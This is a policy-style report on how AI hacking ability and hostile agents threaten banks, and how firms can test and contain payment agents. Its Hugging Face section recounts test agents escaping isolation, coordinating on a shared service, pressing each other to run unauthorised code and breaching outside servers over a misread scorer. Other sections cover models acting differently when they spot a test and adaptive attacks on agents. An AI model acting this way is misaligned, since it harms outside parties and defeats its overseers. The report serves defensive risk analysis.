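The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability in two ways. It gives them separate hacking tasks of increasing length, and it runs "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which an attack takes a long series of steps. In 2024, models could manage only short, self-contained tasks. By mid-2026, the latest models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take skilled professionals days. One task was to work out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.5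 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed about 12 hours.

Recent models also completed both of AISI's harder cyber ranges, which no earlier model had done. These simulated networks were small and undefended. In a real bank, an intruder would also have to evade monitoring software and security staff, so AISI's results don't show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended network without detection. AISI also lists several reasons why its tests might understate what the models can do at their best.

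The Bank of England set out these limits in its July report and said firms should not count on them lasting. The report used evidence up to late June, and within three weeks AI agents had broken into a real company.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

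The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the 898 tasks turned out to be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed-off computer. But they shared one service for installing software, and some discovered that they could leave messages there for other agents to read.

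About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, with some looking for passwords, some looking for weaknesses and others coordinating. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. But agents also got in one another's way, and at least one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

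The agents had already worked out how to produce the proof without solving the task, but they attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions to copy. In either case, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check.

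Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The agents passed the harmful goals to one another without any outsider planting them, unlike in the earlier invoice example, where a fraudster planted the harmful message.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They gained full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They had started with passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

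OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert from a monitoring tool found agents using the software service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, staff found that someone had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

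METR's counts are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and lacked a small fraction of the messages. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

For banks, the incident partly fills the gap in AISI's tests, because Hugging Face was a working company and not a simulation. But it was not a bank, and its defences may be weaker or stronger than a bank's. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards in its public products, and the agents that did most of the damage used an unusually large amount of computing power. A criminal would need access to a similar model and the money to run it. The agents were not very stealthy either, although the delay at OpenAI suggests they didn't need to be.

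In September 2026, the FPC said that incidents in AI testing, of which this was the best known, reinforced its earlier calls for firms to prepare for cyber and operational risks from AI (LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*). The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026)).

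### Attacks that take money directly

The Hugging Face agents took data and code. A fault in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves crypto assets, can let an attacker take the assets themselves. In December 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI agents attacked copies of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together succeeded against 207 of them, and the simulated takings came to about $550 million.

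That total may overstate the models' ability, because they could have read about the older attacks in training. The best agents took $4.6 million from contracts that attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended. Anthropic then had agents examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults. GPT-5 found two new faults worth $3,694, and running it cost $3,476.

A profit of $218 would tempt few criminals, but it would rise to about $1,950 if the cost of running the model halved and the takings stayed the same. Small changes in the model's price or skill can therefore turn an unprofitable attack into one worth repeating on many contracts. These figures don't apply to banks, whose code is mostly private and whose staff can sometimes recall a payment. Smart contracts are closer to a worst case because their code is public and their transfers can't be reversed.

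Criminals can also steal money by persuading someone to send it, without breaking into anything. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of senior colleagues. This kind of fraud is hard for a bank's fraud model to detect because a genuine employee logs in normally and makes the payment, so only the amount and the recipient might look odd.

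The bank can respond by stopping more payments, but this also delays more honest customers. Suppose it handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its model stops 80 of the frauds along with 0.5% of the honest payments, or about 5,000. If AI helps fraudsters make their payments look more ordinary, the model might stop only 50 frauds. To get back to 80, the bank might have to stop 2% of honest payments, delaying about 15,000 more a day to catch 30 more frauds. Shopping agents make it harder to decide how many payments to stop, because their honest payments can look like fraud.

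### Do the same tools favour defenders?

There is a good case that AI helps defenders more than attackers. A bank can use an AI model to search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, whereas an outsider has to probe from a distance. The developers of the most capable models have also given trusted organisations access before the general public. And one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to find a new way into each target. SiliconANGLE reports that banks and technology firms are among the signatories of an open letter urging organisations to give their security teams AI tools.

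The usual reply is that a defender has to repair every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a bank has 1,000 vulnerabilities and repairs 99% of them. If an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the chance of finding at least one is 97%. The bank would have to repair at least 999 to bring that chance below 50%.

However, an attacker who has broken in must still take further steps to steal anything, and each one gives the bank another chance to notice. If the attack needs ten more steps and the bank has a 20% chance of noticing each, the attacker completes all ten unseen only about 11% of the time. AISI's cyber ranges did not include this risk of detection. An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, as OpenAI's staff found in June, so banks may gain more from responding faster than from a longer list of known faults.

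Attackers can also wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to catch up. These may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months, and users can often remove their safeguards. Restricting access to the newest models therefore helps with faults that owners repair within those months, but not with faults in old systems that their makers no longer support. In November 2026 the Bank of England named open-weight models as one of the areas where AI had advanced most since July.

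Large banks can probably keep up with attackers because they have security teams, early access to the best models and the money to run them. Smaller firms and specialist suppliers often have none of these, and a large bank may depend on dozens of them. This is the middle of the Bank's three scenarios, in which large institutions defend themselves well but are disrupted through other companies' software. Buying better defences from the same few AI companies would help the smaller firms, but it would also leave the whole sector relying on one more shared supplier.

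## How do firms predict what their agents will do among hostile ones?

A bank that rents its AI agent from a large supplier still has to decide how much authority to give it. That depends on how the agent will behave when other people's systems try to exploit it, and the bank would like to know this before any money moves. One workable order for the task is:

1. List the other agents that the bank's agent will meet, with their goals, knowledge and access.
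2. Decide whether the opponents in the tests stay the same or adapt.
3. Run the agent against them in a simulation, or by red-teaming, which means having people or other AI systems try to make it fail.
4. Measure the losses and how far each failure spreads.
5. Set limits on what the agent may do.
6. Monitor the agent in use, and repeat the work when something changes.

### A payment agent and its neighbours

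Suppose a bank runs an agent that pays bills for business customers. It reads their emails and invoices and can release up to £5,000 at a time without approval. Larger payments go to staff. The agent makes 9,600 payments a day, or 400 an hour.

| Other party | Goal | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's agent | Receive money it isn't owed | How the bank's agent answers its messages | Send invoices, open accounts |
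| Supplier's billing agent | Get paid early and in full | When the customer paid past invoices | Send invoices and reminders |
| Customer's own agent | Pay bills on time | The customer's balance and plans | Submit, repeat or cancel requests |
| Bank's fraud model | Stop suspicious payments | The payment history | Block or delay a payment |
| Other banks' payment agents | Keep cash in hand | Which payments have arrived | Hold back their own payments |

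Only the fraudster's agent is trying to steal, but the others can cause losses too. A billing agent may learn that customers pay invoices marked "final notice" a week sooner and start marking every invoice that way.

A bank should assume that opponents know any fixed rule its agent uses, because they may be able to work it out by testing. For example, an agent might pay invoices up to a certain limit and refer larger ones to staff. A fraudster who knows only that the limit is below £100,000 can send an invoice for £50,000, see whether the agent pays it, and keep halving the range. Ten invoices narrow the limit down to within about £100.

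A bank that builds only one agent, rather than a system of several, still needs the list, because most of the agents in it belong to someone else. Some practitioners have questioned whether systems of several agents are worth the trouble compared with simpler approaches, according to Goel, in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services*. They did so at a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute, a UK research body, held with the FCA in April 2026 for more than 30 people from banks, insurers and regulators.

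### Opponents that stay the same and opponents that learn

A fixed opponent sends the same stored attacks every time, which makes it useful for comparing versions of an agent. If the old agent failed on 12 of 500 attacks and the new one fails on 3, the new one resists those attacks better, but it may not do better against others, particularly if the developers used the same 500 to improve it.

An adapting opponent revises its attack after each failure. Suppose each new wording of a fraudulent email has a 0.1% chance of fooling the agent. A single stored email will almost certainly fail, but an opponent that tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then keep sending it until the bank notices.

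Opponents also respond to new safeguards. If the bank starts phoning suppliers whose account numbers have changed, a fraudster may first try to change the phone number on file. Before relying on a new safeguard, the bank should let the test opponent respond to it.

### What a thousand clean tests show

Suppose the bank gives its agent 1,000 independent test cases and the agent handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives

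p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

An agent that fails 0.3% of the time would pass the whole test one time in twenty, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but this test can't show it. At a rate of 0.3%, an agent that takes a million actions a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

After n trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To lower the bound to one failure a day at that volume, the bank would need about 3 million trials without a failure. If a person takes a minute to check each result, 1,000 trials take 17 hours and 3 million take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. A panel of current and former heads of model risk management at the April workshop also concluded that people can't write or review enough test cases, so firms will have to generate tests automatically.

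Test cases are rarely independent, which raises the bound. Suppose the 1,000 cases are 20 rewordings of each of 50 situations, and all the rewordings of a situation pass or fail together. The bank then has only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to 5.8%. If the agent fails one case and the bank then changes the agent, the bank can't rerun only that case and claim 1,000 passes out of 1,000, because the other 999 results came from the old version.

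Even with perfect sampling, the bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a combination of words that always makes the agent pay the wrong account. A random test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one. In honest use, an agent that handles a million requests a day would make about ten of these mistakes. But a fraudster who discovers the words will put them in every message, and the agent will fail every time, even though the bank's estimate for ordinary requests is still correct.

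The fraudster may be able to find messages that work without the bank seeing the attempts. If the agent runs on a commercial model, anyone can rent that model and try thousands of messages on it. Some that work there will fail at the bank because the bank's instructions and controls differ, but the fraudster will have a short list to start from.

### Letting an AI attack the agent

The bank runs this search itself when it red-teams with an adapting AI. It gives an attacking model a copy of the payment agent, some pretend money and a goal, such as moving £1,000 to a particular account. The attacker reads each reply and revises its next message. A payment agent suits this test because the ledger shows whether the money moved, but many other agents are harder to score. The workshop panel, for example, thought an LLM could judge a summary but was much less suited to judging an agent's decisions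 and logic.

Participants in a poll at the workshop rated stress tests and adversarial tests as more informative about how agents behave in use than benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) or sandboxes (isolated test environments). Goel notes that the poll left out live testing. It also recorded opinions that nobody checked against later failures. Still, adversarial tests fill the biggest gap in the 1,000 ordinary tests because they use an attacker that searches for exceptions.

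The bank can learn more from the cost of the attacker's search than from its success rate. If the attacker finds a working message on its 4,000th attempt, this doesn't mean that the agent will fail once in 4,000 payments. But at 50p per attempt, the search cost £2,000, so a message that releases a single payment of £4,900 is worth finding. If the bank cut the agent's limit to £1,000, the same message would have to work at least three times to make a profit.

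If the attacker finds nothing, the bank learns only that this attacker failed with this budget. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted OpenAI's in-house attacker almost every time, but OpenAI had trained it against that attacker.

The test should also cover the harness around the model. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises an FCA review from September that describes "harness engineering" as the environment, controls and processes that make a model's outputs useful, safe and reliable. A control can have gaps however good the model is. For example, a £5,000 limit per payment doesn't stop ten payments of £4,900 to the same account. The workshop panel wanted firms to test the harness's design.

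### Using AI to check AI

A bank can also have a second AI system check the agent's work. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, has run a sandbox for generative AI since 2024. One theme of the sandbox's second round was "AI vs AI", the use of AI to manage the risks of other AI.

How much a checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent proposes a wrong payment in 1% of cases and the checker misses one error in ten, 0.1% of payments go out wrong. If the checker runs on a similar model and misses six in ten of the agent's errors, 0.6% go out wrong. Testing the checker on a different agent's errors would not reveal this higher miss rate.

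The fraudulent email can also deceive a checker that reads it. The bank could instead show the checker only the proposed payment, the supplier's payment history and the customer's mandate. The checker would then miss some clues in the email, but the fraudster could no longer write to it directly.

Human reviewers have similar problems. Workshop participants pointed out that reviewers often disagree, and that firms need to give them detailed instructions and lists of exceptions to get consistent judgements. Some suggested that AI judges given the same instructions might be easier to audit. They still wanted people to review a limited number of cases, partly to calibrate the AI and partly because disagreement between reviewers can show that a case is unclear.

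### Simulating many agents at once

An agent can pass every test when run alone and still cause problems when many agents run together. Suppose a payment network can handle 1,000 payments a minute, and agents normally send 900. After a one-minute outage, the agents resend the 900 failed payments along with 900 new ones. The network handles 1,000 of these and rejects 800, which the agents resend with the next 900. The backlog shrinks by 100 each minute and clears in about nine minutes.

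Now suppose each agent sends two requests for every one that fails, to improve its chances. The 800 rejected payments become 1,600 requests, and with the 900 new ones the network receives 2,500. The next minute it receives 3,900. The outage has become a cascade, which a test of one agent on a healthy network would not have revealed. According to Goel, workshop participants thought the most underestimated risk was failures that appear only in live, connected systems.

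Central banks are building a simulation of this kind for investment. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two BIS centres. LLM agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the project compares their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. It looks at how the agents interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to constraints over time, and at what makes their decisions more or less alike.

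According to its poster, BIS's *Project Logos*, the project also plans to study how the agents amplify price moves under stress and whether interventions can change their behaviour. The stress test would be especially useful because agents may be far more correlated in a crisis than measurements from calm markets suggest. In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) described what appears to be the same work and said it could explore how the goals firms give their agents should take account of public policy.

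BIS launched the project by June 2026 and promised a proof of concept and a report. In late November, Business Quarter still described it as work in progress and reported no results. Even from good results, the bank in the example would learn little about its payment agent, because the portfolio managers in the published design compete for returns and nobody tries to trick them into sending money. The results can also depend heavily on the rules of the simulated market, as earlier experiments with herding and simulated bank runs showed.

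A bank could use the same approach on a smaller scale by running copies of its payment agent in a simple model of the payment network. It would have to guess how other banks' agents behave, so it would test a range of assumptions. Recovery under every plausible assumption would be reassuring. If the network recovers only when other banks pay promptly, the bank needs to check whether they do.

### Wargames

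In a wargame, people play the different parties and respond to one another's moves. One team might play a fraudster who has changed a supplier's account number on a Friday evening, while another plays the bank's weekend staff. A copy of the payment agent can also take part. The teams might discover that the only person with authority to stop the agent is on a flight, which automated tests would not uncover.

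At their June 2026 meeting, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium warned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred using wargames to explore how systems might fail, according to the Bank's minutes. They also suggested using wargames to see how systems respond to novel or unexpected data.

A wargame can't show how likely a failure is, and players tend to invent attacks like those they have read about. Scenarios written outside the firm can help. Breeden reports that an industry group co-chaired by the Bank has published two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Consortium members also wanted stress tests in which AI improves faster than expected, for example in payments made by agents. If a bank plans only for today's attackers, its tests will be out of date by the time its agent has been in use for a year.

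### Live trials

A live trial uses real customers, messages and networks. Suppose the bank gives its agent to 500 customers who each make two payments a day, with a limit of £50 per payment. After 60 days the agent has made 60,000 payments. If none went wrong and the payments were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.005%, one-sixtieth of the bound from the 1,000 tests.

This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but weak evidence about attacks, because few fraudsters would bother with a small trial that pays at most £50 a time. When the bank raises the limit to £5,000 and opens the service to everyone, it faces different opponents as well as larger possible losses. One approach discussed at the workshop was to start with tight restrictions and relax them as confidence builds. The bank should run a new red-team test at each stage, because a spotless record under the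 old limit is little help in predicting who will attack under the new one.

The FCA supports trials through its AI Live Testing programme. It planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each and expected to start work with the first in October 2025 (FCA, 2025). The second was due to finish by the end of 2026, and an evaluation report was due in the first quarter of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA speech on the next phase of fintech innovation* (2026). The report may show how to run a trial well, but it will cover too few firms to establish how often agents fail across the industry.

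### From losses to limits

Suppose 200 fraudulent invoices reach the bank's agent each day, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs £3,000. The expected loss is £6,000 a day, which the bank might accept as a cost of doing business.

That average does not show what happens when a fraudster finds a message that works every time. If the message affects 5% of the agent's 400 payments an hour, at £4,900 each, the bank loses £98,000 an hour. It loses about £294,000 if staff notice after three hours, and £5.9 million if the fraud runs for a 60-hour weekend. How quickly staff detect the fraud therefore matters as much as how well the agent resists it. Workshop participants rated whether monitoring can catch harmful failures in time as one of the hardest questions to answer credibly.

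The bank also needs to measure how far one deception can spread. If the agent saves a false account number for a supplier that 300 of the bank's customers pay, it can misdirect 300 payments. A test that ends after the first payment would record a loss of £4,900, when the possible loss is nearly £1.5 million.

The bank can use these figures to set a limit. If it is willing to lose £250,000 in one incident and takes three hours to notice, the agent should send no more than about £83,000 an hour to accounts added or changed in the past week. A fixed rule outside the model can enforce this. The bank can set the limit without knowing how likely the fraud is, as long as its three-hour estimate is right.

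The limit also delays honest payments. If honest customers want to send £120,000 to new accounts in the last hour of the month, almost a third of the money has to wait for staff approval. The bank could raise the limit for that hour, but a fraudster who knew this would attack then.

Staff can hardly approve every payment at this scale. At two minutes each, 9,600 payments a day would take 320 hours, the work of 40 people. If staff review only 5% of the payments, two people are enough. Consortium members said in June that human approval was widely relied upon but might not be practical in all contexts. Approvers may also be looking at the same corrupted record as the agent.

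### When the agent does something unexpected

Test results describe the agent as it was when the bank tested it. If a system has five components and suppliers update each one once a month, the combination changes about every six days, so a two-week test will always be out of date by the time it ends. For this reason, Consortium members want firms to test both the whole system and its individual parts.

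Performance can also decline when no one has changed the software. In model drift, the data no longer resemble those the developers used, so the model makes more mistakes. Suppose the share of wrong payments at a bank rises from 1% to 2% after an industry adopts a new style of invoice. The fault could lie with the agent that reads invoices, the one that matches them to suppliers or the one that schedules payments. The Bank of England's minutes for October 2025 record that some Consortium members stressed how hard it is to find where drift occurs in a chain of agents. If the bank has stored what each agent received, it can replay the inputs from old and new invoices through each agent separately to find the fault.

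The Bank of England and FCA's survey suggests that firms put more effort into checks before launch than after it. Legal 500 reports that controls on data risk before deployment were more common than continued monitoring and review.

A Consortium workshop proposed a four-step method for cases where an AI system's outputs no longer match expectations. The firm identifies the type of failure, detects how it shows up in observable signals, works out the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applies controls chosen in advance to contain it. Here is how the bank might use the method after a surge in payments to recently changed accounts:

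| Step | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of failure | A planted account number, a faulty model update or an honest change by a supplier |
| Detect it through signals | Changed accounts per hour, complaints from suppliers, payments to accounts only days old |
| Find the minimum evidence | The original email, the saved note, the model version and the result of each fixed check |
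| Apply a control chosen in advance | Hold payments to recently changed accounts and let the others continue |

The method is useful mainly because the bank can do most of the thinking before anything goes wrong. If it decides in advance that it would need the original email to tell a planted account number from an honest change, it will know to keep the email. A log of only completed payments would show the loss but not the cause. The method works less well for failures that fit none of the listed types, so the bank also needs a cautious default, such as having staff review every payment to a new account.

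### Agents that behave differently under test

An agent may also perform better in a test than in use, for instance because it has seen the test before. In the trading experiments described earlier, Gemini 3.5 Flash was much less likely to sell on a false report when the text matched the real hoax from 2013. A bank that tested its agent only with famous frauds could overrate it.

Agents can also react to the test itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so because of what they believed about how their test was scored. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their models sometimes write during a task that the scenario looks like a test. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it fails in use. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and never fails those, but fails 1% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate in testing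 will be 0.2%, a fifth of the rate in use.

Banks can reduce this problem by making the tests more realistic. Fake customers called "Test User 1" and accounts that always hold exactly £10,000 are easy to spot. The bank can run the same cases with and without these clues and compare the results. A difference would suggest the agent is responding to the clues, but matching results don't rule out a response to other clues the bank has overlooked.

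Another option is a shadow trial, in which the agent receives copies of real requests and proposes payments, while staff decide what the bank pays. Because the requests are real, the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. But fraudsters see only how the staff respond, so they can't adapt to the agent. A shadow trial is therefore better for finding ordinary mistakes, and the bank still needs red-teaming to learn what an adapting opponent could do.

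### What one bank cannot see

The bank also doesn't know how many competitors use the same model, what instructions they gave it or whether a fraudster has already succeeded elsewhere. It may not even see all of its own agent's steps. The workshop panel warned that if the agent runs on a vendor's system and the vendor keeps the records, the bank may be able to test only the agent's inputs and outputs.

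Some failures are too small for one bank to detect. Suppose ten banks each misdirect about 100 payments in a normal week, and an update to a shared model raises this to 110. Each bank's weekly count already varies randomly by about 10, so none of them is likely to notice. Their combined total rises from 1,000 to 1,100. If the banks' other errors are unrelated, that total varies randomly by only about 32, so the rise would stand out to anyone who added up the counts.

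The Consortium's workshop on contagion made a similar distinction. Problems can spread visibly within minutes of a supplier's failure, whereas related errors may build up slowly and become apparent only when firms compare results. Members said effective tests could therefore require several firms. The workshop suggested that supervisors ask whether each firm can use AI systems safely, and also whether the wider system can observe, test and contain their behaviour. Another group suggested that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs.

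A joint test of payment agents might send the same false supplier notice to several banks' agents in a shared test network. It would show whether the agents make the same mistake and whether one bank's response disrupts the others. Each bank would have to reveal something about its weaknesses, and competition law limits what rivals may share. A supervisor could run the test and give each bank only its own results and the total for all banks.

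Incident reports are easier to arrange. According to Legal 500, the FCA plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses. For a payment agent, a near-miss might be a fraudulent payment that only the spending limit stopped. From these reports, other banks would learn about an attack before it succeeded. But firms can report only what they notice, so a rise in reports could mean more attacks or better monitoring.

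The Consortium's co-chairs said in June that a final publication later in 2026 would bring together the workshops' results. The minutes only outline the methods and give no example of a firm that has used the four steps or taken part in a joint test.

### What is public about firms' own methods

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI, drawn from its supervision, its contacts with the industry and its test programmes. The publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

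The examples of poor practice show that some firms have not yet reached the harder questions. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, and that others introduced tools before deciding who would deal with problems. Some accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm had to redesign a product when the supplier retired the underlying model. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

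Better examples include a firm that tested AI-written replies to complaints on a sample of customers before using them, and another that designed its service so that it didn't depend on a single AI provider. The FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, but none of the examples in National Law Review's account is a test against an opponent that adapts. The case studies come from firms in contact with the regulator, so they don't show how common each practice is.

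Banks have disclosed little about how they test agents against hostile ones. These accounts of the FCA's examples don't name the firms. People from Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Morgan Stanley attended the April workshop, but its rules prevented anyone from attributing a remark to a person or firm. JPMorganChase has described its safeguards under its own name, but without test results. Outsiders therefore can't compare banks' methods or tell whether a bank that reports no failures tested its agent well or hardly at all.

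Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed report would help attackers. Participants at the workshop also expected financial firms, regulators and academics to disagree most about what counts as sufficient evidence, so a bank that published its results might face criticism that a competitor that publishes nothing would avoid. But a bank could state how many attacks it tried, whether the attacker could adapt, how much the search cost and what share succeeded, without publishing any of the messages that worked.

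## What could stop a failure that spreads between firms?

A failure at one firm can spread to a bank, however well the bank tests its own agent. Banks, exchanges and regulators can interrupt the failure at several levels, from a single payment to a whole market. A control that covers more firms can contain a larger failure, but it also stops more harmless activity.

| Control | Where it acts | What it can stop | How fast it must act | Harm it can do |
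|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval above a threshold | One action | A large mistaken or fraudulent payment or trade | Before the money moves | Long queues, or approval without real checking |
| Spending and rate limits | One agent or firm | Runaway orders, repeated fraud, floods of retries | At once | Delays to honest payments at busy times |
| Kill switch | One firm | A fault that staff can't yet identify | Seconds for trading, minutes for most payments | Other firms wait for money that doesn't arrive |
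| Circuit breaker | One market or several | A cascade of sales | Seconds to minutes | A rush to sell before the halt |
| Recovery of core services | After the failure | A long loss of payments or access to accounts | Hours | Restored errors, or an overloaded substitute |

### Human approval

Suppose a bank's agents make 10,000 payments a day, and the 2% that exceed £5,000 account for 60% of the money. If staff spend two minutes on each of those 200 payments, they can check most of the money in under seven hours of work. Having staff check only payments above a threshold therefore partly answers Breeden's June 2026 objection that relying on a person to oversee every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic.

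The threshold works less well in a crisis. Suppose the bank normally gets 25 approval requests an hour, and one employee can handle 30. If worrying news leads customers to move their savings and requests rise to 150 an hour, the queue grows by 120 an hour. After three hours, 360 payments are waiting, which is 12 hours of work. The people and banks expecting that money are short of cash, although nobody decided to stop payments.

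Approval also fails when the approver doesn't read the warning. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Fixed limits blocked $255 billion of it. The trader overrode a pop-up that listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 without scrolling. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices in several European countries briefly fell. UK regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. The FCA now asks firms for meaningful human oversight of AI, not what National Law Review calls "a box-ticking exercise".

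Checking will get harder as agents work for longer between approvals. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has described plans for agents that run by themselves for hours, but said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns (The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*). An employee who approves the last step of a four-hour task has to trust the earlier steps or spend a long time retracing them.

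Careful approval of trades does little to prevent herding. If agents at fifty funds all propose to sell after the same news report, the approver at each fund sees only that fund's sale, which looks sensible on its own.

### Spending and rate limits

Limits on each agent have a similar gap. Suppose 1,000 agents are each allowed to sell up to £10,000 of a share per minute, and buyers can absorb £2 million per minute without a steep fall in the price. Together, the limits allow sales of £10 million per minute. A limit of £2,000 per agent would be low enough, but a broker can't work that out without knowing how many agents other brokers' customers run.

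An exchange or a payment network is better placed than any one of its users to limit requests, because it receives everyone's. A payment network could, for example, accept only one retry per failed payment until its backlog clears. This does little harm to honest users, since sending the same request five times doesn't get more money through. A limit on selling does more harm, because some sellers need the cash that day.

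How a loss limit works matters as well as its size. Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes got much worse when a loss forced agents to sell, but not when it only stopped them from trading.

### Kill switches

A kill switch is most useful when a firm knows that something is wrong but not what. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. If the loss built up evenly, staff could have prevented most of it by switching off all trading in the first five minutes, without finding the forgotten code. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. Cancelling doesn't undo completed trades, so the firm still needs people who can manage what it has already bought.

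Switching off a payment system can harm other firms. Some members of the AI Consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down one system but also impedes payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's minutes of February 2026. Suppose two banks each pay the other £1 billion a day. If a kill switch stops the first bank's outgoing payments but not its incoming ones, that bank ends the day with an extra £1 billion and the second bank is £1 billion short. The second bank may then hold back its payments to a third.

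In November 1985, a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government securities to its customers and collecting payment, but it still had to pay for the securities coming in. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. The Fed could do this because only one bank was affected and it had good collateral. If twenty banks switched off their automated systems on the same afternoon, the Fed would have to judge twenty loan requests at once.

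A narrower switch would do less damage. The bank could remove an agent's authority to start payments and let staff or a simpler program send payments that customers had already approved. But this works only if the bank keeps the older process running and some employees still know how to use it.

The Consortium members who study high-risk uses of AI suggested that firms may need their own circuit breakers, with triggers set in advance. An automatic trigger acts without waiting for staff to decide, but it will sometimes stop a healthy system. One false stop a month may seem acceptable to a single bank, but 40 banks with that rate would have more than one a day between them, and each stop would leave other banks waiting for money.

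### Do circuit breakers calm or hasten selling?

A circuit breaker halts trading, which gives traders time to check the news and find cash to buy with. But traders who expect a halt may sell while they still can, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Whether a fund gains by selling before a trading halt depends mostly on how long the halt would last. Suppose prices have fallen by 6%, a 7% fall closes the market for the day, and a fund must raise £10 million by the evening or pay a £1 million penalty. If the fund waits, there is a 30% chance that the market closes first, so waiting has an expected cost of £300,000. Selling at once means accepting a price 2% lower, which costs £200,000, so the fund sells and pushes the market closer to the limit. If the market would instead pause for only 15 minutes and the delay would cost the fund £50,000, waiting has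 an expected cost of £15,000, so the fund waits.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this reasoning. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January the market reached the first limit, then reached the second within minutes of resuming trading. The same thing happened on 7 January, and the market closed about half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to hurry. A theoretical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) also produces a magnet effect, with prices becoming more volatile as they approach the limit. But Chinese shares were already falling on bad news, so neither the episode nor the model proves that the rule caused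 the rush.

The US evidence is more favourable. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% and triggered a 15-minute halt on four days. It never reached the next limit of 13%. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading and found no significant magnet effect. But three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. The group's members also ran or used the system they were judging. And a halt doesn't stop a fall that has a real cause. The index ended one of those days down 12%.

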